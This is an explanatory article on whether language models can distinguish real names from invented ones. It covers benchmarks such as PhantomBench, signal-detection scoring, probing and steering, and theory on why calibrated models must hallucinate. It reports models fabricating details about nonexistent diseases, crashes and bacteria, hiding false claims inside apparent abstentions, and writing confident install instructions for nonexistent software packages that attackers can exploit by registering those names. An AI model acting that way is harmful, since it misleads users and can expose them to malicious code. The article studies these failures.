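# Existence questions: can language models tell what they learned from what was made up?

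## What does an existence question test?

An existence question asks a language model whether a named thing is real, as in "Is there anything called X?" X may be a person, place, book, conference or technical term. Researchers ask about both real names and names they invented for the test, then compare the answers to see whether the model can distinguish what it learned in training from what wasn't in its training data. A model that can't may describe an invented disease as fluently as a real one.

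A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions come close to what the text contains. Whatever the model retains about Jane Austen, for example, is spread across these weights, because it does not keep the text itself. The weights are its only memory unless someone connects it to a search engine or pastes a document into the conversation. It has no index of names, so it cannot look up a new name to see whether it appeared in the training text.

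*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which presents a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, gives examples of a real name and an invented one. *Computational Methods in Systems Biology* is a real conference. A program made the name *Methods in Intelligent Human* by joining "Methods in", a common opening for conference names, to a fragment of another name.

A model may answer "yes" to the real conference for several reasons. It may have read about the conference often enough to describe it. It may have seen the name in a few reference lists, enough to recognize it but not to learn any facts about the conference. Or it may never have seen the name, and answer "yes" because the name is worded like other conference names or because the model answers "yes" to nearly everything. The answer is the same in every case, so only a test that also includes invented names like *Methods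 in Intelligent Human* can begin to show whether a "yes" rests on memory.

### Existence, training and recall

Three things can be true of an entity: it exists, it appeared in the model's training text, and the model can recall something about it from its weights. All three are usually true of famous entities, which makes the three easy to confuse, but any one can be true without the others. A hamlet can exist without anyone having written about it online, and a name can appear twice in the training text without the model being able to recall anything about it.

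Fictional entities are the clearest example of things that a model remembers well but that do not exist. A model that judged by familiarity alone would call Sherlock Holmes real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to transfer beliefs between versions of a model, therefore treats fiction as a separate class. Its test set has 50 real entities, 49 fictional ones such as Holmes and Elizabeth Bennet, and 47 made-up ones such as Rhaela Durcett and the Dornwick Plateau, for which the researchers searched the web and found no match. The researchers also averaged the model's probability of "real" over several wordings, and kept real entities only if the average was above 0.5 and the others only if it was below. This removed five entities, four of them made-up names. The filter suits a study of changing beliefs, but the remaining names cannot show how often a model mistakes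 made-up names for real ones.

Benchmarks tend to treat existing as the same as appearing in training text, because only the latter can be checked. Jung and Gonen count a name as non-existent if it has no exact match, under any of four capitalization patterns, in Dolma v1.7, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. They reason that real terms and entities nearly always get written down somewhere. This is a fair rule of thumb, although the search establishes only that one string is missing from one collection. Most of the 23 models they tested were trained on other text, but OLMo-7B was trained on Dolma v1.7 itself, so for that model a count of zero does mean that the exact name was absent from its pretraining text.

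The wording of the question also affects how often models accept invented names. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark with invented names, uses prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." This is a presupposing question, which takes the thing's existence for granted. To answer it well, a model has to recognize that the name is unfamiliar and then contradict the user's premise, and it can fail at either step. An existence question removes the need to contradict the user, and models accept fewer invented names when researchers ask that way.

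### Four kinds of item

A thorough test would use four kinds of name. The training cutoff in the last row is the date when the developers stopped collecting training text.

| Kind of item | Exists? | Met in training? | Facts to recall? | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known entity | Yes | Many times | Yes | "Yes", with correct facts |
| Obscure real entity | Yes | A few times | Some or none | "Yes" if the name is familiar, with only the facts the model can recall; otherwise "I don't recognise it" |
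| Fabricated entity | No | No | None | "I don't recognise it, and it may not exist" |
| Real entity later than the cutoff | Yes | No | None | "I don't recognise it, and it may be newer than my training" |

A fabricated company and a company founded after the cutoff, the last two rows, have both left no trace in the weights. The model therefore cannot tell them apart from memory unless the name itself contains a clue, such as a date. The honest answer in both cases is "I don't recognise that name", with the possible reasons. Answering "no such thing exists" would be right for the fabricated company but wrong for the new one. Benchmarks made only of fabricated names cannot detect this error because they give full credit for either reply.

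A model is sometimes justified in answering with a flat "no". If it doesn't recognise the name of a supposed nineteenth-century American president, that is close to proof that there was no such president, because it would certainly have encountered a real one in training. Failing to recognise the name of a village proves very little, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the model would have been to encounter the thing if it existed, and for obscure entities that likelihood is low.

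Fabricated entities should be compared with obscure real ones, because telling Jane Austen from Rhaela Durcett is too easy to reveal much. The invented names also have to resemble the real ones, or a model can sort them by style. Jung and Gonen had two English speakers rate real and invented terms and names for plausibility and specificity. The invented technical terms matched rare real terms on both measures, but the raters found the invented entity names noticeably less specific than real ones, so a model's success on those names could come partly from their vagueness.

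### The same problem in people

Psychologists distinguish recall, which is producing an answer, from recognition, which is picking it out when it appears. The feeling of knowing falls between the two, when a person cannot produce a name but is sure it is in memory. In the standard procedure, which Hart introduced in 1965, people who cannot answer a question rate their chance of picking the answer from a list, and then try to pick it. Koriat reported in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993) that these ratings are better than chance but far from perfect.

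Hart proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor in the mind that directly detects whether an answer is stored, much as a computer can check a directory for a file's name without opening the file. Koriat argued instead that people base this feeling on whatever comes to mind while they search for the answer, and that they cannot tell at that moment whether what comes to mind is correct. When people tried to remember nonsense strings, their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they came up with, whether or not the letters were correct.

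A question's familiarity can also make people feel that they know the answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, review experiments in which seeing some of a question's words beforehand strengthened this feeling but did not improve people's ability to answer. In their model, familiarity first determines whether a person searches for the answer, and what the search turns up then matters mostly when familiarity was high. In one of their examples, Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in. Nobody got it right, 42 per cent named a wrong state, and those with no answer still had a strong feeling of knowing.

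A made-up name built from familiar parts is the sort of cue that would mislead a person in this way. The human experiments cannot show whether it misleads a language model through a similar process. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrow the term for a model's judgement of whether it can answer a question, and state that their work does not validate the human account.

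The closest human counterpart to an existence question is the over-claiming questionnaire. In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with a set of products, none of which existed. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues mixed invented items with real ones. Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten subjects, and people rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. Three of every fifteen items are invented, and these are called foils. The foils on the physical-science page are "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax", listed among real terms such as nebula, photon and plate tectonics.

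The mixture lets the researchers score separately how well a person tells real items from foils and how readily the person claims to know items, real or not. In a preliminary study with 44 students, the first score correlated 0.48 with an IQ test, and the second correlated 0.40 with the students' opinion of their own general knowledge. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 twice, got a perfect score both times and dropped the questionnaire from the study. Either these foils were too easy for that model or the published test was in its training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on harder foils.

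### Scoring: discrimination and threshold

The scoring method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements made on uncertain evidence. For example, if a researcher asks a model about 100 obscure real entities and 100 fabricated ones, and the model accepts 90 of the real ones, its hit rate is 0.90. If it also accepts 16 of the fabricated ones, its false-alarm rate, or rate of false acceptances, is 0.16.

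The theory supposes that each name produces some amount of familiarity, more on average for real names than for fabricated ones, with overlap between the two groups. The model answers "yes" whenever the amount exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

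Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.16) is −0.99. The model's d′ is therefore 1.28 + 0.99, or about 2.3. A d′ of 0 would mean that the model could not tell the groups apart.

Now leave the familiarity of every name as it was and move only the threshold:

| Threshold | Real accepted (of 100) | Fabricated accepted (of 100) | Total rejected (of 200) | d′ |
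|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99 | 50 | 51 | 2.3 |
| Original | 90 | 16 | 94 | 2.3 |
| Strict | 74 | 5 | 121 | 2.3 |
| Very strict | 59 | 2 | 139 | 2.3 |

A developer who moved the model from the original threshold to the very strict one could truthfully report that false acceptances had fallen from 16 per cent to 2. But the model would also reject 41 per cent of real entities, up from 10, and would be no better at telling real entities from fabricated ones. It would improve only if the overlap between the two groups shrank. For example, a model that still accepted 90 per cent of real entities but only 5 per cent of fabricated ones would have a d′ of 2.9.

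A false-acceptance rate therefore means little by itself. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) calls testing items from only one group a surprisingly common mistake, and gives the example of someone who says "yes" to every face they saw earlier, who may have an excellent memory or none. Similarly, a model that rejects every name would get a perfect score on a benchmark of only fabricated entities. Jung and Gonen's main measure has this weakness, but they also tested existing concepts and found that the models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on real ones too. So at least part of the difference between models looks like a difference in threshold.

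*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the formula's limits. The formula assumes that familiarity follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. If it doesn't, d′ changes with the threshold. The formula also can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items in each group, so 0 acceptances out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

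If the model gives a graded score instead of just "yes" or "no", such as the probability it assigns to "yes", researchers don't have to choose a threshold. They can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real entity scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Under the assumptions behind d′, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The model in the example would have an AUROC of about 0.95.

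The same measure works for other judgements. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on new facts. Its accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but its AUROC for judging whether it could answer a question fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a model can rank nearly every real name above every fabricated one and still answer "yes" to all of them if its threshold is too low. A high AUROC also does not imply good calibration, which requires that claims assigned a 90 per cent probability are true about 90 per cent of the time.

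### Looking inside the model

A model can have a good internal signal and still answer badly because its threshold is wrong, so researchers also examine the computation that leads to its answers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token, the model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. At the last token of a name, the list can contain information about the whole name, including anything the layers have retrieved from the weights.

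A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to detect some property. They might run a model on a thousand real and a thousand fabricated names, record the residual stream at the end of each, and fit a formula that multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the total also separates real from fabricated names that were not used in the fitting, the residual stream contains information that distinguishes them. But the probe may be detecting spelling or style, and even a probe that does track memory cannot show that the model uses the information.

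With a probe, the researcher decides beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activity instead. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the residual stream as a sum of components from a very large set, using only a few at a time:

residual stream ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list of numbers, and each a is the strength of that pattern at the current token, which is usually zero. Each such component is called an SAE latent. Researchers work out what a latent responds to by collecting the passages where it is strongest. They might label a latent "unknown entity" if it is active on fabricated names and inactive on famous ones, but the label is their interpretation of the examples and can be wrong.

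Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects behaviour. They add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and compare the output with the model's normal output. The direction can come from an SAE latent, from a probe, or from subtracting the average activity on one group of names from the average on another. If adding an "unknown entity" direction makes the model answer that it has not heard of Jane Austen, the direction has some influence on the answer. Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction will disrupt a model, so careful researchers also check that random directions of the same size do not have the same effect.

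## How often do models accept things that do not exist?

Published false-acceptance rates run from below 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the model, the names and, heavily, the type of question. The same model can reject nearly every invented name when asked whether the thing exists, but supply facts about most of those names when asked for a place or date.

For several years, researchers have built tests from invented names. UnknownBench and HypoTermQA came out in 2024 and HalluLens in 2025. Jung and Gonen object that most earlier tests cover few subjects or rely on a language model to invent the names. Their benchmark, PhantomBench, is much larger and gives the most detailed results.

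### How PhantomBench makes its names

PhantomBench has 62,411 invented names, which a program made from 17 lists of real names. Of these, 36,901 are terms, such as diseases, scientific concepts and legal phrases. The other 25,510 are entities, such as festivals, elections, accidents and battles.

The program creates a made-up term by replacing half the words in a real one with words from other terms or blends of two words. For example, it turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" joins the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule". It creates made-up entities by joining fragments of real names, as with *Methods in Intelligent Human*.

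This method often produces a real name by accident. The program first generated 109,573 names, and Jung and Gonen removed 31,001 of them (28 per cent) because they appeared in the Dolma collection. About 3,400 of the removed names had only one match in the collection, so a larger collection would probably have matched more of the generated names.

Some real names did get through. Jung and Gonen had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check 2,260 of the names using web search, and it flagged 104 (4.6 per cent) as existing. A second check found that 156 names had a close variant in Dolma, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients". Errors of this size could matter because some models accept only about 4 per cent of the names when asked directly whether they exist, and in principle all of those could be real. But when the researchers removed the flagged names and recalculated the results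 for eight models, no rate changed by more than 1.12 percentage points. Removing the names with variants changed no rate by more than 1.70 points.

Invented terms with an obvious meaning are a harder problem. One example from the benchmark is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by the drug has accepted a name that is missing from Dolma, but it may not have told the user anything false. The results are consistent with models accepting invented names more often when the meaning is obvious. Six models that took the full benchmark explained, on average, 47 per cent of the invented names in a list of diseases, which includes "hemophilia lymphoma", but only 22 per cent of those in another medical list, which includes "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". Real words inside a name might also make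 the whole name seem familiar, and these averages cannot separate the two explanations.

### The question makes a large difference

Each name goes into four types of question. One is an existence question. The other three are presupposing questions, which ask what the name means, when the thing happened or first appeared, and where, although "What does X mean?" presupposes less than "Where was X discovered?"

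Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether each response is an abstention. Jung and Gonen define abstention broadly, to include any response that expresses uncertainty, points out a problem with the question, asks for more context or answers a corrected version of the question. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses that do not abstain. The judge doesn't need to check facts, because there should be no facts about an invented name. Four people labelled 120 of the responses, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

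The six models that took the full benchmark are small ones with 7 to 12 billion weights. On average they failed on 16.2 per cent of existence questions and 33.4 per cent of questions about meaning. The differences between models were larger still. Over all four types of question, Google's Gemma 3 12B failed 73.3 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed 7.3 per cent of the time. (The number before "B" is the number of weights in billions.)

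Jung and Gonen tested more models on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives the percentage of responses that treated the invented name as real.

| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Terms: place | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning | Entities: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 22 | 8 | 24 | 36 |
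| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 85 | 48 | 86 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4 | 55 | 73 | 5 | 62 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 9 | 67 | 59 | 15 | 67 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 31 | 14 | 38 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 19 | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 27 | 9 | 31 | 28 |

The gap is widest for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that lets users set how much it reasons before answering. At low effort, it accepted 4.1 per cent of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 72.7 per cent when asked about their place. The terms were the same, so the model must have rejected at least two thirds of them on the first question but accepted them on the second. Its failures on the place question therefore can't all come from misclassifying the terms as real.

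Low rates of accepting made-up things could simply reflect a strict threshold for calling something real, but there is an independent figure for Llama 3.3 70B. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* removed from its test set the four made-up names that this model had judged to be real. They were 8 per cent of the original 51, the same as the model's rate on PhantomBench's invented entities. The model also classified nearly all of the real names correctly, which is some evidence against a strict threshold, but many of those names were famous, so the comparison was easy.

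Failure rates depend on what a question asks about as well as on presupposition. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 14 per cent of existence questions about terms but on only 4 per cent of questions about place and 1 per cent of questions about date. Jung and Gonen suggest that this is partly because a question about a date calls for a specific answer, whereas a question about meaning allows many plausible ones. They found higher failure rates again on other open-ended questions, such as what a term is used for or why it has its name.

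Small models that companies have deployed can also fail badly on questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices, using 110 such questions, including ones about the properties of nonexistent entities. The model invented an answer to 69.1 per cent of them, compared with 26.4 per cent for a comparable Gemma model and 12.7 per cent for a Llama model. The audited model wrongly declined only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable questions.

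### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Larger models did not always do better, though they remember more of their training text and so might be expected to notice more easily that a name is missing. Among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, results improved with size up to 14 billion weights, but the 32-billion model did worse than the 14-billion one on every type of question. On questions about the place of invented entities, the 32-billion model failed 43 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the 14-billion model. The gap between the two Llama models on those questions was even larger, with the 8-billion model failing 4 per cent of the time and the 70-billion model 36 per cent.

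These reversals are mostly in the presupposing questions. On existence questions, the larger Llama model was slightly better than the smaller one for terms and about equal for entities. This suggests the larger model was no worse at rejecting invented names, but more likely to go along with a question that assumed they were real. The two models come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, so differences in training could explain the pattern as easily as size.

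Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did well on existence questions and badly on the rest. Jung and Gonen report that these models hallucinate more than others, although Gemma 3 12B, which is not in their reasoning group, had the highest rates in most columns. It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. When GPT-OSS 20B was raised from low to medium effort, its failure rate on questions about the place of invented terms fell from 73 to 44 per cent. But the 44 per cent covers only the questions it finished answering within the length limit, which were a quarter of the total at medium effort and almost none at high effort.

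Specialised training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, failed on 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, failed on 76 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the original. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral 7B, failed on 90 per cent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for the original.

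### Abstentions can also contain inventions

The broad definition of abstention makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 made specific claims about some related thing. They checked these claims on the web and found something false in 11 of the responses, or about one in six of the 64 abstentions.

One of their examples is the *Delta Air train crash*, an invented accident. When asked where it happened, Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. The researchers marked this as a hallucination.

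A model can also swap in a similar name without telling the user. A model asked about "deathinducing excitation" may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. The description may be accurate, but the user is likely to think it applies to the term in the question. The benchmark cannot reliably find all such cases.

### Models treat rare real names much like invented ones

To see whether the models abstained selectively, Jung and Gonen also asked about real names. They called a name common if it had at least 500 matches in Dolma and rare if it had no more than 15. Many models abstained far more often on invented names than on common ones, but the models that abstained most did so often on both.

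*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on real entities from a database of facts, gives an unusually clear example of two models with different thresholds for answering. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8 per cent of the entities correctly, so they appear to have learned about the same amount. But Gemma described 58.7 per cent wrongly and abstained on 3 per cent, while Llama described only 30.0 per cent wrongly and abstained on 31 per cent. Llama was also more cautious than Gemma on PhantomBench.

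A model that is cautious on one test may not be cautious on another. GPT-OSS 20B declined 55.9 per cent of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, which are all about real entities, but on PhantomBench at low effort it gave a place for most of the invented entities. The two benchmarks use different questions, so their figures can't be combined into a d′. Neither result is enough on its own to call the model cautious or reckless.

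In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen calculated how often the model abstained for each combination of eight models, four question types and two kinds of name. Combinations with more abstentions on invented names also tended to have more on rare real names. Across the 64 combinations, the abstention rates for invented and rare real names had a correlation of 0.777, compared with only 0.306 for invented and common names.

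They also sorted the abstentions into five types: expressing uncertainty, suggesting that the user meant something else, asking for context, guessing at a meaning from the parts of the name, and assuming that the thing exists but declining to give the detail. They then compared the mix of types using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The median distance between invented and rare names was 0.09, while each was more than 0.4 from common names. When models abstained on a common name, they more often assumed that the thing existed and replied, for example, that it was not the kind of thing that has a date.

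Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare real ones in tests. This would be useful because checking thousands of answers about obscure diseases is slow, whereas any confident answer about an invented disease must be wrong. The evidence supports using invented names to predict which models and questions will produce more abstentions, but it doesn't establish that models abstain equally often on invented and rare names. If a model abstained on 80 per cent of invented names and 40 per cent of rare ones for one question, and on 60 and 20 per cent for another, the two rates would be perfectly correlated but 40 percentage points apart.

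This similarity makes models less useful for checking whether something exists. If a model responds to a rare disease and an invented one in the same way, its "I don't recognise that" does little to help the user tell which one they have come across. Rare things resemble invented ones because of how models learn from text, which the next section covers.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in a registry. A registry such as npm, for the language JavaScript, lists every package it offers, so it is much easier to check whether a package exists at a given moment than whether a disease or a festival does. Mistakes can also be dangerous, because an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows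 the model's instructions. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil as worded. Some asked for a package or feature that did not exist, and others for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The researchers gave these requests, and 91 similar ones that could be fulfilled, to 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often the models wrote code with no basis in anything real.

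| Model size | Impossible tasks | Invented packages and features | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but the improvement on invented packages was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.059). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, with 671 billion weights, accepted all 22 of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked to use *dotenv-vault-lite*, which was not in the registry, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted the same request. The researchers ran models of up to 32 billion weights in a compressed form and larger ones at full precision, which makes the comparison by size less reliable.

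A likely reason for the difference is that a model can work out that a task is impossible from general principles, which textbooks and papers often repeat. No such principle rules out a package called *dotenv-vault-lite*, so a model can reject it only by noticing that it has no memory of the name.

The models were good at catching names that looked wrong. They accepted a misspelled package name only 14 per cent of the time, but a correctly spelled invented JavaScript package 94 per cent of the time. PhantomBench reports a weaker effect in the same direction. Models accepted an invented name slightly more often if it closely resembled the real name the program had based it on.

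All of these requests were worded as if the package existed, and the models did worse when the requests sounded more routine. They wrote baseless code for 64 per cent of requests framed as examples for internal documentation, compared with 43 per cent of those framed as coming from a user learning the language. Each request appeared in only one framing, so part of this difference may come from the requests themselves.

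Dasu and colleagues score responses more strictly than Jung and Gonen. They count a response as a hallucination if it warns that a package may not exist but still includes code for it, whereas PhantomBench's judge might count the warning as an abstention. Of the hallucinations in the code benchmark, 19 per cent were responses of this kind and 66 per cent were confident code with no warning. Because of this difference in scoring, rates from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

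The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so they rarely erred by being too cautious. But the researchers did not specifically choose obscure packages for these requests, so this was not a hard test of whether the models could recognize real ones.

MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, had the best result on invented packages and features, accepting 31 per cent of them. It sometimes reasoned until it reached the length limit, and it gave no answer to 28 of the 361 requests. Its predecessor, MiniMax-M2.7, had the same problem less often, and when Dasu and colleagues reran nine of its unfinished responses, six became refusals. Some of GPT-OSS 20B's unfinished responses on PhantomBench might also have been refusals if completed, in which case the acceptance rates for its finished answers are too high.

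### Claimed knowledge of invented bacteria

Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models how much they knew about bacteria that do not exist (*Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*). This resembles the over-claiming questionnaire for people, since the model rates its own knowledge instead of giving facts. The 200 names form four sets of 50, and some are much more believable than others. One set joins two English words, as in *Blue Apple*, and another joins two Latin words. A third attaches an invented species to a real genus, as in *Escherichia phantasmus*, and the last a real species name to an invented genus, as in *Pseudobacterium coli*.

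The model had to choose "limited", "intermediate" or "extensive" knowledge. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed "NA", for no knowledge. The best models chose "intermediate" or "extensive" in at most 0.5 per cent of cases, and the worst in about 65 per cent. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range becomes 0.5 to 92 per cent. This wider count is less fair for the version without "NA", where "limited" was the lowest level available.

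The best models' rates are far below the 7.3 per cent that Llama 3.1 8B, the best of six models, averaged across all questions in the full PhantomBench. But the task was easier in at least two ways. *Blue Apple* would fool few people who know what bacterial names look like, and a menu that includes "no knowledge" prompts the model to consider that possibility. A model that picks "NA" from the menu might still describe the habitat of *Escherichia phantasmus* if a user asked where it lives.

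### What is known about the strongest models

Neither large benchmark includes the strongest current models. The newest commercial model in PhantomBench is Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on every type of question except existence questions about terms. The code benchmark includes only open-weight models. The results also describe models working from memory alone. Many commercial chatbots search the web before they answer, and Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps them reject an invented name, because the search finds nothing. Searching helps less with rare real things, where it may find a little and the model may make up the rest.

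AI companies publish some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a score of 80.0 per cent for honesty on questions with false premises, up from 76.0 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A leading model in April 2026 therefore still failed about one in five of these questions. False premises include more than invented names, since a question can also contain a false claim about a real person or book.

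Anthropic's cards for later models concentrate on a different measure, AA-Omniscience, which is a set of factual questions that the model answers from memory. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, both report results on it, and neither has a separate section on false premises. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Opus 5 scored 0.49 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57.

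These scores are weak evidence of how a model handles invented names, because a model can raise its net score either by knowing more or by abstaining when it would have been wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, while another answers 70 correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Both have a net score of 0.50, but the second gives twice as many wrong answers. A question about an invented name has no right answer, so only the readiness to abstain would help.

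According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 improved mainly by abstaining when uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by answering more questions correctly. Mythos 5 also gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of the four sets of questions. Opus 5 gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5. If these models are also readier to answer questions about names that were not in their training data, they will accept more invented names even as their net scores stay high.

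## Why are rare real things hard to tell from invented ones?

On PhantomBench, models responded to rare real names much as they did to invented ones. Part of the reason is statistical and applies to any program that learns from text. A few people and places are written about often, but most are rarely mentioned. A real village that a model never read about leaves no more trace in its weights than an invented one, and a single mention may leave only slightly more.

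Statisticians can estimate how much a collection of text leaves out. Since 2023, researchers have used this estimate to predict how often a language model will produce falsehoods, at least before its developers train it to admit when it doesn't know something.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a model is trained only on ten notices, each giving one person's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Jane Austen, and the other three are about people who appear only once. How likely is an eleventh notice from the same source to be about someone new?

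One way to estimate the chance that the next notice is about somebody new is to set aside each of the ten notices in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. Setting aside an Einstein notice leaves three others about him. The other nine fail to mention the person in only three cases, one for each person who appears once, so the chance is roughly 30 per cent.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the number of documents. It estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next item from the source is not already in the collection. Ten notices give only a rough estimate, but the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of documents, so a hundred times as many documents give about a tenth of the error.

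The 30 per cent is a share of future notices, not of people, and those notices could be about thirty people or three million. The three people the model read about once matter because they show how often the source turns up somebody new. The estimate doesn't imply that the model has forgotten them, and the model might remember their birthdays perfectly.

The missing mass does not always shrink as a collection grows. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that when a few things are very common and many are rare, the share of things that appear exactly once often stays about the same as the collection grows. For example, the minutes of a public meeting may contain facts that appear nowhere else. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can turn a fact that appeared several times into one that appears once.

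### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala used the missing mass to show that a certain kind of model must sometimes produce falsehoods. Their argument is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. By contrast, a model that has learned arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it.

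The model also has to be calibrated over whole statements. This means that if we group all the statements to which the model gives the same probability, the total probability it gives each group equals that group's share of real text.

In the birthday example, about 30 per cent of future notices will be about new people, so a calibrated model has to give about 30 per cent of its probability to notices it has never read. But it can't tell which of them are true. Even if it had the right name, only one date in 365 would be correct. Nearly all of that 30 per cent therefore goes to false notices, so a model that writes notices according to its probabilities will write false ones nearly 30 per cent of the time.

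The simplest version of their result holds for at least 99 per cent of the training sets that a source could produce:

false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true ÷ false) − 7/√n

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false. "Facts seen once" is the Good–Turing estimate, "true ÷ false" is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of documents. Suppose half of all lunch facts appear exactly once across a million documents, there are a million false ones for every true one, and miscalibration is 0.02. Then at least 0.50 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 47 per cent, of the model's output must be false.

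This version is of little use for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which usually cancels the other terms. A later result, described below, works for birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real models work under harder conditions, which would mostly add falsehoods. A more restrictive assumption is that, on average, all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what someone ate for lunch, but not for statements that follow a pattern.

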